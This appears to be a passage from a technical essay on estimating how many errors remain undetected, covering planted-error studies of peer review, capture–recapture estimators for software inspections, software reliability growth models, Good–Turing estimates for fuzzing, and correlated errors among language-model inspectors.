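Grading errors by type and severity allows a better estimate. Write *n*ₖ for the number of natural errors found in category *k* and *p*ₖ for the share of planted errors found in that category. Then

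$$\hat{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{p_k}.$$

Suppose a study plants equal numbers of subtle, clear and blatant errors, and reviewers find 40% of the subtle ones, 70% of the clear ones and 90% of the blatant ones. In the same papers they find 40 subtle, 35 clear and 18 blatant natural errors. The overall detection rate of 67% implies that they missed about 47 natural errors. Dividing the number found at each severity by the detection rate for that severity instead gives 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 natural errors, of which they missed 77. With this second method, the planted errors don't need the same mix of severities as the natural ones.

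The errors still need to be equally hard to find within each category, and severity is an imperfect guide to how hard an error is to find. Reversing a cited paper's conclusion is a blatant error, but a reviewer who doesn't open the cited paper may not be able to notice it. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that their severity levels are not comparable between types of error.

Planted errors in every category may be too easy to detect because of how experimenters make them. Experimenters usually alter one passage and leave the rest of the paper unchanged, so a careful reader can notice the contradiction. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in the paper to make sure that each error was detectable. But a scientist who starts from a wrong assumption may apply it consistently throughout the paper, leaving no contradiction to find. Nguyen and colleagues add that errors written by a language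 model may be of a kind that language models can easily detect.

Grading does not help with categories of error that nobody plants. Zubeldia and colleagues, for instance, left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because it is hard to establish objectively when a paper has these faults. Grading also does not help when reviewers find neither planted nor real errors in a category, as with Alharbi's reversed trends, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

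### Reviewers who expect errors

The *BMJ* reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. Schroter and colleagues point out that this could have made them more careful, because someone was watching, or less careful, because the papers weren't real submissions. Some reviewers found the original articles while searching the literature. Some of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder for errors.

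Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted. Even a general warning like this may raise the detection rate above the rate in routine work. In Alharbi's experiment, instructions to cross-check numbers and figures similarly raised language models' detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, which can't be explained by nervousness about being tested.

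The estimate for the test papers can still be correct if reviewers take extra care. Suppose the papers contain 100 natural errors, and reviewers normally find 30% of both natural and planted errors but find 45% of both when they suspect a test. They will find 45 natural errors and 45% of the planted ones, so the formula still gives the correct total of 100. However, the test would suggest that they miss 55% of errors in their ordinary work, when they miss 70%. If reviewers instead learn to spot planted errors, for example by comparing a manuscript with the published original, the estimate for the test papers will also be too low, as it is when software testers get used to the seeded errors.

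## Comparing independent inspectors of software documents

The accuracy of an estimate based on planted errors depends on how closely those errors resemble natural ones. Capture–recapture avoids this problem by using natural errors that somebody has already found. Two people inspect the same document separately, and the errors one person finds are used in place of planted errors to test the other. If the second inspector finds 60% of the errors the first one found, the second inspector's detection probability is probably about 60%.

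*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the underlying tagging method to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. Basin proposed it for pairs of software testers in 1973, and George Pólya for pairs of proofreaders in 1975.

Eick, Loader and colleagues brought the method to software inspection at AT&T's Bell Labs in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). In an inspection, several people read a requirements document, a design or a program and list its errors. An estimate of how many they missed helps the team decide whether to inspect it again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) reports that each of the 13 Bell Labs inspections found between about 15 and 200 errors. Nobody knew the true numbers, so in later work the Bell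 Labs researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they could not know what they had all missed.

### The two-inspector estimate

Suppose a document contains *N* errors, and inspectors A and B find each one with probabilities *p* and *q*. A finds about *a* = *pN* errors and B finds about *b* = *qN*. If they work independently, they both find about *c* = *pqN* of the same errors. Multiplying *a* by *b* and dividing by *c* cancels the unknown probabilities, which is the argument Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes to Pólya:

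$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{c}.$$

Subtracting the errors that at least one inspector found from the estimated total leaves an estimate of the number both missed, (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. For example, if A finds 30 errors, B finds 24 and they share 18, the estimated total is 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The inspectors don't need to be equally good. In this example, A's estimated detection probability is 75% and B's is 60%.

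Like the seeding formula, this one is undefined when there is no overlap, and Chapman's correction again fixes that. The uncorrected formula also gives an estimate of zero missed errors whenever one inspector finds everything the other did, even if each found only three. With the correction, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{c+1} - 1.$$

This gives 39.8 in the example, or 3.8 missed errors instead of four. Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's figure is often too low. They calculate a probability for each possible number of missed errors, and the distribution has a long upper tail. If every total was equally likely beforehand, their method gives an average of about five missed errors in this example. The standard deviation is about 3.6, which is large given that each inspector found well over half of the errors.

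### When some errors are harder to find

The derivation assumed that A is equally likely to find every error, and so is B. In practice, an error that is easy for one inspector tends to be easy for the other. Write *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ for the probabilities that A and B find error *j*, and *p̄* and *q̄* for their averages. With many errors, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)/(\bar{p}\,\bar{q})}.$$

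The covariance is positive when the same errors are easy for both inspectors, and the estimate is then too low.

Suppose a document has 100 easy errors that each inspector finds with probability 0.5 and 100 hard ones that each finds with probability 0.05. Each of the two inspectors finds about 55 errors, 50 easy and five hard. They share about 25 easy errors and, on average, a quarter of a hard one. The estimated total is therefore 55 × 55/25.25, or about 120, but the true total is 200. Together the inspectors find about 85 errors, so the estimated number remaining is about 35, while the actual number is about 115.

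The inspectors worked independently, and each found 27.5% of the errors. But B found 46% of the errors that A found, because those were mostly easy to find. Judging B by A's errors therefore makes B's detection rate look much higher than it is.

Estimating the easy and hard errors separately, as one can with planted errors of different severity, does not fix this, because the inspectors share too few hard errors to estimate how many there are. The estimate for the easy errors is correct, at 50 × 50/25 = 100. But each inspector finds only five hard errors, and they will usually have none in common. Chapman's formula then gives 35 hard errors, or 17 if they share one, when the true number is 100.

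It is also difficult to tell which errors are hard to find. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) grouped errors by how many inspectors had found them. Briand and colleagues report that the inspectors read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors, and that the estimates were too low when the errors were not grouped. Separating the errors that more than 40% of the inspectors had found from the rest improved the estimates but left them too low. Separating the errors that only one inspector had found made the estimates too high.

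### Models for several inspectors

With more than two inspectors, one can count how many people found each error, which provides some information about how much difficulty varies. Software researchers borrowed four models from wildlife biology:

| Model | Errors differ in difficulty | Inspectors differ in skill | Estimators that Briand and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | Maximum likelihood |
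| Mt | No | Yes | Maximum likelihood, Chao |
| Mh | Yes | No | Jackknife, Chao |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | Chao |

The *t* stands for time, because biologists catch more animals on some days than on others, and the *h* stands for heterogeneity. The two-inspector formula belongs to Mt. In Mth, the chance that an inspector finds an error is the inspector's skill multiplied by the error's ease of detection. Mth still can't represent specialists, because it assumes that a more skilled inspector is better at finding every error.

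The *jackknife* estimator for Mh starts from the fact that the number of errors found is too low as an estimate of the total, and asks how much lower it would be with one inspector fewer. Let *k* be the number of inspectors, *D* the number of different errors they found, and *f*₁ the number that exactly one of them found. Removing one inspector loses the errors that only that person found, which is *f*₁/*k* on average. If the shortfall is proportional to 1/*k*, this is enough to work out what an unlimited number of inspectors would find:

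$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1.$$

More elaborate versions also use the numbers of errors that two, three or more inspectors found. The assumption about the shortfall is a convenient approximation, and the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, if four inspectors each have a 50% chance of finding each of 100 equally hard errors, they find about 94, including 25 that only one of them found. The formula then estimates a total of 112.5 errors instead of 100.

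### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao's estimator for Mh avoids assuming anything about how difficulty varies. Let *f*₂ be the number of errors that exactly two inspectors found and *f*₀ the number that nobody found. If every inspector finds error *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, independently of the others, the expected numbers are

$$E f_0 = \sum_j (1-p_j)^k, \qquad E f_1 = k\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{k-1},$$

$$E f_2 = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\sum_j p_j^2(1-p_j)^{k-2}.$$

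The term for each error in the middle sum is the square root of the product of its terms in the other two sums. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of such a sum is never larger than the product of the other two, so

$$\left(\frac{E f_1}{k}\right)^2 \le E f_0 \cdot \frac{2\,E f_2}{k(k-1)}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad E f_0 \ge \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{(E f_1)^2}{2\,E f_2}.$$

Chao's estimator replaces the expected counts on the right-hand side with the observed counts to estimate the number of missed errors. The two sides are equal only if all errors are equally hard to find. In the example with 100 equally hard errors, the estimator gives exactly the right total. If difficulty varies in any way, the estimate is too low on average.

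The lower bound may be far below the true number of errors. Suppose four inspectors read the document with 100 easy and 100 hard errors. They find about 112 errors, 42 of them found by exactly one inspector and 39 by exactly two. Chao's estimator gives a total of 129 and the jackknife gives 144, but the true total is 200. Doubling the number of inspectors from two to four raises the number of errors found from 85 to 112, but raises Chao's estimate only from 120 to 129. There is no upper bound, because a document could contain any number of errors that nobody is likely to find.

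The estimator is also a lower bound only on average. If 12 errors are each found by only one of three inspectors and just one other error happens to be found by exactly two, the estimate is 48 missed errors. One more error found by exactly two inspectors would halve that estimate. If no error is found by exactly two, the formula fails.

Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, apply the estimator outside software, to decide when people searching a large collection for relevant documents can stop reading. It did well on several datasets in their simulations. Relying on a lower bound to decide when to stop is slightly risky, though, because it tends to make the search look more complete than it is.

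### Tests on documents with known errors

Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals there had read requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Two of the documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, were 16 or 17 pages long and had 27 or 29 errors. The other two were 27-page specifications of satellite ground software with 15 to 18 errors.

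The researchers knew how many errors they had put back into the documents. The errors in the cash machine and parking garage documents were ones their writers had originally made, and those in the satellite specifications had been discovered later in development. This makes them more realistic than invented errors. But somebody had found each of these errors before, so the "true" totals leave out any that everyone missed.

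Six to eight people read each version of a document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size from these readers (for example, 20 teams of three from six) and compared each team's estimate with the known total. They measured the relative error, which is the estimate minus the true number, divided by the true number.

The estimates were generally too low. With two inspectors, the median relative error was −36% for M0, −45% for the maximum-likelihood version of Mt and −52% for the jackknife. With three inspectors, it was −28% for M0 and the jackknife and −34% for Mt. With four or more, the models that allow errors to differ in difficulty had a median error of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues had judged errors beyond 20% too large for practical use, so they advise against using capture–recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless it has already been shown to work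 in the organisation concerned.

The jackknife does poorly with two inspectors partly because of its formula. With *k* = 2 the estimate is *D* + *f*₁/2, which cannot exceed one and a half times the number of errors found. If two inspectors find fewer than two thirds of the errors, the estimate is therefore too low, however little their finds overlap.

Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero, but were occasionally very inaccurate. The largest estimate from any team of three was 15 times the true number. Chao's Mh estimator also produced no estimate for 13% of the teams with fewer than four inspectors, while the jackknife almost always produced one. Briand and colleagues therefore recommend the jackknife for teams of four inspectors, and either the jackknife or Chao's Mh estimator for teams of five.

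Allowing for differences in skill as well as difficulty didn't help much. These inspectors were experienced professionals, so their skills may have been too similar for it to matter. It might help more with a team that includes trainees.

When an estimate of the total number of errors is off by 16%, the estimate of how many remain can be off by much more, which matters to a team deciding whether to inspect again. Suppose four inspectors find 20 of 29 errors and the estimated total is 16% too low, at about 24. The team would think that about four errors remain when nine do.

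Scaling up the estimates could help if they are usually too low by a similar amount. Briand and colleagues tried this, correcting each document's estimates by the typical error on the other documents. This brought the median error close to zero. But for jackknife estimates from two inspectors, it multiplied the variance by 3.7 and left many estimates wrong. The worst underestimates stayed too low, and estimates that had been nearly right became too high.

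A rough estimate may still be good enough for deciding whether to inspect again. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated two-person code inspections, varying the inspectors' skill and the number and difficulty of hard errors. They found that Chapman's estimator led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a low standard for comparison, but it was common practice. In a Hewlett-Packard survey they cite, over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything.

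Asking the inspectors for an estimate may also work. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated what share of the errors their inspection had found, and the median error of their estimates was zero. Individual estimates can still be far off.

### Later evidence and natural errors

Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) simulated inspections at Bell Labs in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*. According to Briand and colleagues, Vander Wiel and Votta found that the jackknife tended to overestimate severely rather than underestimate, and they preferred Mt. The NASA data did not confirm this. The disagreement may arise because the jackknife overestimates when errors are similarly hard to find and inspectors find most of them, as in the example with 100 equally hard errors.

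*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviewed the software studies. Most of them evaluated estimators, and a majority of these evaluations recommended the jackknife for Mh. The review found few reports of anyone using capture-recapture in ordinary work and called for more.

Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, tested the models on requirements documents that students had written for a real project, and added no errors of their own. The estimated number of defects was too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but Walia and Carver still considered the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

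The overestimates are hard to interpret. When errors are natural, researchers can compare an estimate only with the errors somebody eventually found, so part of the apparent overestimate could be real errors that both inspections missed.

### Inspectors who look for different things

Heterogeneity makes estimates too low because inspectors find the same easy errors. If inspectors specialise, the covariance can become negative and the estimate too high. Suppose again that there are 200 errors, but that 100 are errors of logic and 100 are errors in how parts of the system connect. A finds half of the logic errors and 5% of the connection errors, while B does the opposite. Each still finds 55 errors, but they now have only about five in common, so the estimate is 55 × 55/5 = 605.

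The individual counts and the true total of 200 are the same as when the estimate was 120, and only the overlap has changed. Someone who didn't know how the inspectors worked couldn't tell whether a small overlap meant that many errors remained or that the inspectors had divided the work sensibly.

This matters because specialising is a good way to inspect. The NASA experiments also tested a technique in which each inspector reads from an assigned perspective, and Briand and colleagues left those sessions out of their analysis. A team that divides the work will probably find more errors but be unable to estimate the rest with these formulas. Inspectors who discuss the document beforehand have the opposite problem, since they will find more of the same errors and the estimate will be too low.

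### Deciding whether two findings are the same error

All of these estimates depend on how many errors more than one inspector found, so somebody has to decide which reports describe the same error. Two inspectors may notice the same error in different places and describe it differently. In the NASA data, two people went through the inspectors' lists and merged the duplicates.

Small mistakes in matching the inspectors' errors can greatly change the estimated number of missed errors. Suppose the inspectors who found 30 and 24 errors share 18, but whoever compares their lists recognises only 15 of the matches. The estimate rises from 4 to 9. If that person instead recognises all 18 but also matches three pairs of different errors, the estimate falls to 1.3. Objections that aren't real errors make the estimate too high, because they add to one inspector's count and usually not to the overlap.

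Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested an automated way of matching bug reports. Two reports match if fixing the underlying cause of either one would also fix the other. Simple similarity measures first discard most pairs, then a language model judges the rest. On 307 findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the method found 65 or 66 of these each time and added at most one false match. It would be useful to repeat the test on ordinary prose, where it is often less clear what counts as the underlying cause.

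Gadrich and Katriel show how to estimate the number of errors without matching one inspector's finds to the other's, if two inspectors check many items. Both inspectors will tend to find more errors in items that have more errors than average, so the covariance between their counts can replace the number of shared finds. If the inspectors' average counts per item are *r̄*₁ and *r̄*₂ and the covariance is *S*₁₂, the estimated number of errors per item is *r̄*₁*r̄*₂/*S*₁₂.

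The estimate needs many items to be precise. With ten errors per item and detection probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, its standard deviation is about 2.5 with 100 items and about 1 with 500. The method also assumes that the number of errors per item follows a Poisson distribution. If errors cluster so that the variance is twice the mean, the estimate will be about half the true number.

### Language models as inspectors

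Running a language model again costs much less than adding a human inspector, so four or five AI inspectors would be an affordable way to follow Briand and colleagues' advice on how many inspectors to use. It is unclear whether the AI inspectors would be independent enough of one another.

Two runs of the same model are clearly not independent inspectors. Paina and colleagues asked coding agents to find bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When they compared bugs of the same type, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped a median of 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

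Using two runs of Luna as the inspectors, instead of Luna and the maintainers, could greatly lower the estimated number of bugs. At medium effort, Luna reported an average of 2,774 bugs per run and found 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers fixed. Treating Luna and the maintainers as two inspectors gives a rough estimate of 2,774/0.076, or about 36,000 bugs. If one run found 48% of what another run found (6.3 times 7.6%), the estimate from two runs would be only about 5,800.

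The higher figure is probably too high, because agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bug and some of Luna's reports were wrong. The lower figure is almost certainly too low, because a single run of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, reported 8,285 bugs. Evaluators judged 85% of all agents' findings valid. If the same share of Sol's reports were real and distinct, Sol found about 7,000 bugs, which is more than the total implied by the two Luna runs.

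More runs of the same model would not solve this. A hundred runs might give a good estimate of how many errors the model can find, but no information about errors it always misses.

Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Capture–recapture depends on whether models miss the same errors, which is slightly different from whether they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

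Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language models judge the same cases and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the models' errors. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how many errors the inspectors find. If two inspectors each find a share *p* of the errors and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the two-inspector estimate is roughly

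$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \rho(1-p)/p}.$$

With *ρ* = 0.21, the estimate is 83% of the true total when *p* = 0.5 and 54% when *p* = 0.2. In the second case, the inspectors of a document with 200 errors would together find about 65 and estimate that 43 remain, when 135 actually remain. The best agent in Paina and colleagues' tests found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, so *p* = 0.2 may be more realistic for hard inspection work.

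Some published correlations exaggerate the problem. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, over 568 yes-or-no questions. Even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors on such questions, because an unlikely event surprises all of them at once. Mistakes in the reference standard also inflate correlations, because two judges who are both right will both be marked wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, along with shared training and a tendency to read instructions too literally.

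## Extrapolating the rate of discovery in software testing

Capture–recapture needs several people to search the same work separately, but companies rarely test software that way. More often, one team runs tests for months while programmers fix the errors it finds, and the main record is a log of when each error was found. A *discovery curve* plots the cumulative number of errors found against the amount of testing. It usually rises steeply at first and then flattens as errors become scarcer. Analysts fit a formula, called a *software reliability growth model*, to the curve to predict the total at which it will level off. Subtracting the errors already found from that total gives an estimate of how many remain.

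### The Goel–Okumoto model

Suppose a program contains *a* errors and testers find each remaining one at the same constant rate *b*. The number they find per week is then *b* times the number left, so discovery slows as programmers fix errors. The expected number found by time *t* is

$$\mu(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}).$$

Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published this model in 1979. The curve levels off at *a*, and *b* determines how quickly it gets there.

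With *a* = 120 and *b* = 0.05 a week, testers find about six errors in the first week. After 40 weeks they have found 120 × (1 − *e*⁻²), or about 104, and are finding about 0.8 a week. About 16 errors remain. Another 40 weeks of testing would leave about two.

The team has to estimate *a* and *b* from the curve, which is nearly impossible until the curve bends. After five weeks, the testers in the example have found about 27 errors. They would also have found about 27 in a program with 240 errors and *b* = 0.0235, and the two curves stay less than one error apart until then. By week 40, they would have found 146 errors in the second program and 104 in the first. A single inspector's counts are ambiguous in the same way.

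Other models assume a different shape. In the S-shaped version of Goel and Okumoto's model,

$$\mu(t) = a\,\bigl(1 - (1 + bt)\,e^{-bt}\bigr),$$

the rate of discovery starts at zero, peaks at time 1/*b* and then falls. This could suit a project where the first tests mostly repeat what the developers have already run. The choice of shape affects the estimate even when both curves agree on the present. If testers have found 104 errors in 40 weeks and are now finding 0.8 a week, the original model gives 16 remaining errors, but an S-shaped curve with the same total and the same current rate gives about 10. There are also models in which the curve never levels off, so they give no total at all.

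### Four releases at Tandem

*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) compared predictions for parts of four software releases with the errors found in their first year of use. The releases came from Tandem Computers, whose customers needed their systems to run continuously. Wood had weekly counts of serious errors and of the hours that test programs had run. To protect confidential data, he rescaled all the counts so that the total number of errors found in testing Release 1 was 100.

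The Goel–Okumoto model gave these results at the end of testing:

| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four predictions were close. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, which may be why only eight errors were found. Release 3 was similar to Release 2 with some additions, and its testing began before Release 2's had finished. Wood therefore treated the two as one release that had received new code partway through. He adjusted the discovery times to what they would have been if the new code had been there from the start, and this "two-stage" model gave the combined prediction of 33.

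Wood also adjusted the prediction for Release 4, adding other groups' test hours to the total because those groups had reported many of the errors. He writes that he made such changes while the models were being developed, not in hindsight, but he also says he looked into Release 2 because its prediction was much too high. The combined figure is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the figures for Releases 1 and 3, and four releases from one company are a small sample.

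The predicted total depended heavily on the model. For Release 1, where testers and users together found 134 errors, the Goel–Okumoto model predicted 133. The S-shaped version predicted 102, which would have left only two errors for users to find. Two other S-shaped models predicted 111 and 112. The Pareto model, which lets errors differ in how often they cause failures, predicted 462. Before the release, there would have been little basis for choosing between these models except experience with earlier releases.

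The predictions also depended on how Wood measured the amount of testing. Those above use the hours that test programs ran. When he used calendar weeks for Release 4, he got no prediction until week 15. The predicted total was then 457 errors, and it fell to 85 by week 19, while the prediction from running time only moved from 48 to 52. Testers and users eventually found 51. Counting test cases also worked badly, because testers ran many short, simple tests early on.

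### How stable the estimates were

Wood wanted the predicted total to change by no more than 10% from week to week, since managers would not believe a model that predicted 50 remaining errors one week and 200 the next. Predictions usually stabilised after about 60% of the test period, but Release 3 took longer. One week before its estimates began to stabilise, the model predicted 5,000 errors in total, and by the end it predicted 84.

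A stable estimate can still be wrong. Ten weeks into testing Release 1, testers had found 75 errors and the model predicted that 23 remained. Testers and users later found another 59. The predicted total rose gradually from 98 to 139 before settling at 133, so the change in any single week would have given little warning.

The confidence intervals were wide. At the end of testing Release 4, the most credible of Wood's methods gave a 90% interval of 51 to 106 errors in total, or 9 to 64 remaining. These intervals assume the model is correct, so they don't account for disagreement between models.

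Researchers have also fitted curves to inspection results. For example, they have ranked errors by the number of reviewers who found each one and extended the resulting curve. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* cites several studies in which both this method and estimates from the overlap between reviewers' findings were too unreliable for practical use.

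### Why the curve can flatten too early

A discovery curve flattens when errors run out or when testers do less work. In the example with 120 errors, discovery falls by about 5% a week because the errors are running out. Suppose instead that the program contains thousands of errors, the testers find six in the first week, and their effort then falls by 5% a week. They will again find about 104 errors in 40 weeks, and anyone who plots discoveries against calendar time will conclude that 16 remain.

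Measuring effort in test hours removes this mistake, but an hour of testing late in a project may be less productive than an early one. Wood remarks that "the code also learns the old tests", meaning that programmers have already fixed the errors those tests can find. Running the same tests again will produce a flat curve no matter how many other errors the program contains.

The Goel–Okumoto model also assumes that programmers fix each error immediately and correctly. An unfixed error may stop tests from reaching the code behind it, so test hours accumulate without finds and the curve flattens, then may rise again after the repair. Repairs can also introduce errors, which testers are less likely to catch because they usually test repaired code less thoroughly than the original. Mainly because of these new errors, the US National Academies conclude that growth models have "at best, limited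 use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. This seems a little harsh given Tandem's results, though few organisations will have data as good.

The assumption that every error is equally easy to find is probably the least realistic. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published data on how often errors in the company's products caused failures for customers. About a third of the errors each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running time, while about 2% each caused one at least once every five years. The frequent errors therefore each caused failures at least 1,000 times as often as the rarest ones.

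Suppose, for simplicity, that a program has 100 errors. 20 of them each cause a failure about once in 50 years of running time, and the other 80 each do so about once in 5,000 years. A company tests the program on 100 machines. After one year (100 years of running time) it will have found about 19 errors, and after two years about 23. A Goel–Okumoto curve through these two points levels off at 24 errors, so the company would estimate that one error remains when there are actually about 77.

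A single user can usually ignore an error that appears once in 5,000 years, but if 10,000 customers run the program, each such error will cause about two failures a year. Rarely triggered errors can also be serious, and an attacker may trigger them on purpose.

Adams's data also complicate the comparison at Tandem. Wood checked his predictions against errors that somebody encountered, and errors that almost never cause failures would mostly be missing from both the test data and the field data. The Goel–Okumoto model may therefore have predicted how many errors customers would report without accurately estimating how many the programs contained. Nobody knows the true number, so the Pareto model's estimate of 462 may be less wrong than it looks next to the 134 errors found.

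### Why coverage matters

A test cannot reveal an error in code that it never runs. Suppose that the tests in the first example run only 70% of the program, and that errors are spread evenly through it. The curve will level off at the 120 errors in that 70%. The whole program contains about 171, so 67 or 68 remain after 40 weeks instead of 16.

Malaiya and Denton (1998), in *Estimating the number of residual defects [in software]*, therefore replace time with *test coverage*, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. They argue that coverage directly measures how thoroughly the program was tested, so the estimate no longer depends on how productive each hour of testing was. They report that this gave more stable estimates than existing methods on actual test data.

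Coverage also has limits. A test may run a faulty line with inputs for which the result happens to be correct, or may not check the result at all. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, argues that even if passing tests cover every branch of a program, they give no confidence that it is correct. This is true of coverage alone, but low coverage is still a good reason to distrust a flat discovery curve.

### The chance that the next test finds something new

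One can also estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new, instead of counting the remaining errors. Böhme does this for fuzzers, which are automated testing tools. He uses a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. In fuzzing, the "species" are usually paths, the routes that inputs take through the program's code.

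Let *n* be the number of inputs tried and *f*₁ the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, we can pick one of the *n* inputs at random and imagine that it came last. It would have revealed a new path only if no other input took the same one, and the probability of picking such an input is *f*₁/*n*. The next input should have nearly the same chance of revealing a new path if the fuzzer keeps generating inputs in the same way. This reasoning does not assume that all paths are equally likely, so the variation that spoils the Goel–Okumoto estimate is not a problem here.

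Böhme illustrates this with a fuzzer called AFL running on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated rate of discovery was therefore one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate fell to one new path for every 1.3 million inputs, or about one every 15 minutes at AFL's speed.

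None of the inputs had crashed the program. An input that crashed it would have counted as something new, so the same figure is an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input crashes it. The bound covers only errors the fuzzer can detect. If the library silently produces the wrong image, the fuzzer will not count this as an error.

Many errors can also remain when each input has only a small chance of revealing a new one. In the example with 80 very rare errors, a new failure becomes unlikely in any given month of testing long before testers have found most of the errors. Böhme estimates the total number of paths with Chao's estimator, and the figures imply totals of about 6,400 after 12 hours, 5,200 after a day and 5,400 after a week.

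### When one run covers many pieces of code

Fuzzers often record which blocks of code an input reaches instead of treating its whole path as one species. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the Good–Turing estimate can then be far too high, because a single run may reach hundreds of new blocks.

In their invented example, a program has a rarely used branch about 1,000 blocks long. After 99 runs, four blocks have been reached exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters the long branch, so 1,021 blocks have now been reached exactly once, and the estimate rises to 10.21. That is a bad estimate of the expected number of new blocks per run, and it cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

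Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one block no other run reached. Three of the 100 runs did, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of this estimate was a fifth of the usual formula's. A tester who stopped once the estimated risk fell below a chosen threshold would waste about seven times as much time with the usual formula. The usual formula overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it when deciding whether to stop testing.

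### From inputs to users

A fuzzer's inputs do not resemble what people do with a program, so a low chance of finding a new path by fuzzing is weak evidence of what users will encounter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing formula to the errors people encounter when trying out a program before its release. If they encounter errors 500 times, and 20 of the errors occur only once, the estimate is 20/500, or 4%.

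The title overstates what the method does, because the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common errors and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%.

The 4% is also a share of encounters with errors, not of users. If each encounter has a 4% chance of involving an unknown error, someone who runs into ten errors has about a one in three chance of meeting at least one unknown error.

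The bound may also fail after repairs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that it includes errors hidden behind other errors, because users must get past the others to reach them. This works for the program as people tried it, but if a known crash kept most of them from signing in, fixing it could expose users to many errors that nobody had had a chance to report.

The data must record how many users each error affected, as automatic crash reports can. Public bug lists are unsuitable because people usually file one report per error, no matter how many users it affects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated data.

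### Fuzzers that learn from what they find

The Good–Turing formula assumes that the chance of reaching each path stays the same throughout. AFL violates this assumption by design. When an input takes a new path, AFL saves it and alters it to make further inputs, which raises the chance of finding similar paths. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting distortion *adaptive bias*.

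In the libjpeg-turbo run, the discovery curve seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths shortly before the six-hour mark. AFL then suddenly found many more, reaching 4,944 after 12 hours. Someone who had stopped at the apparent plateau would have missed at least two fifths of the paths.

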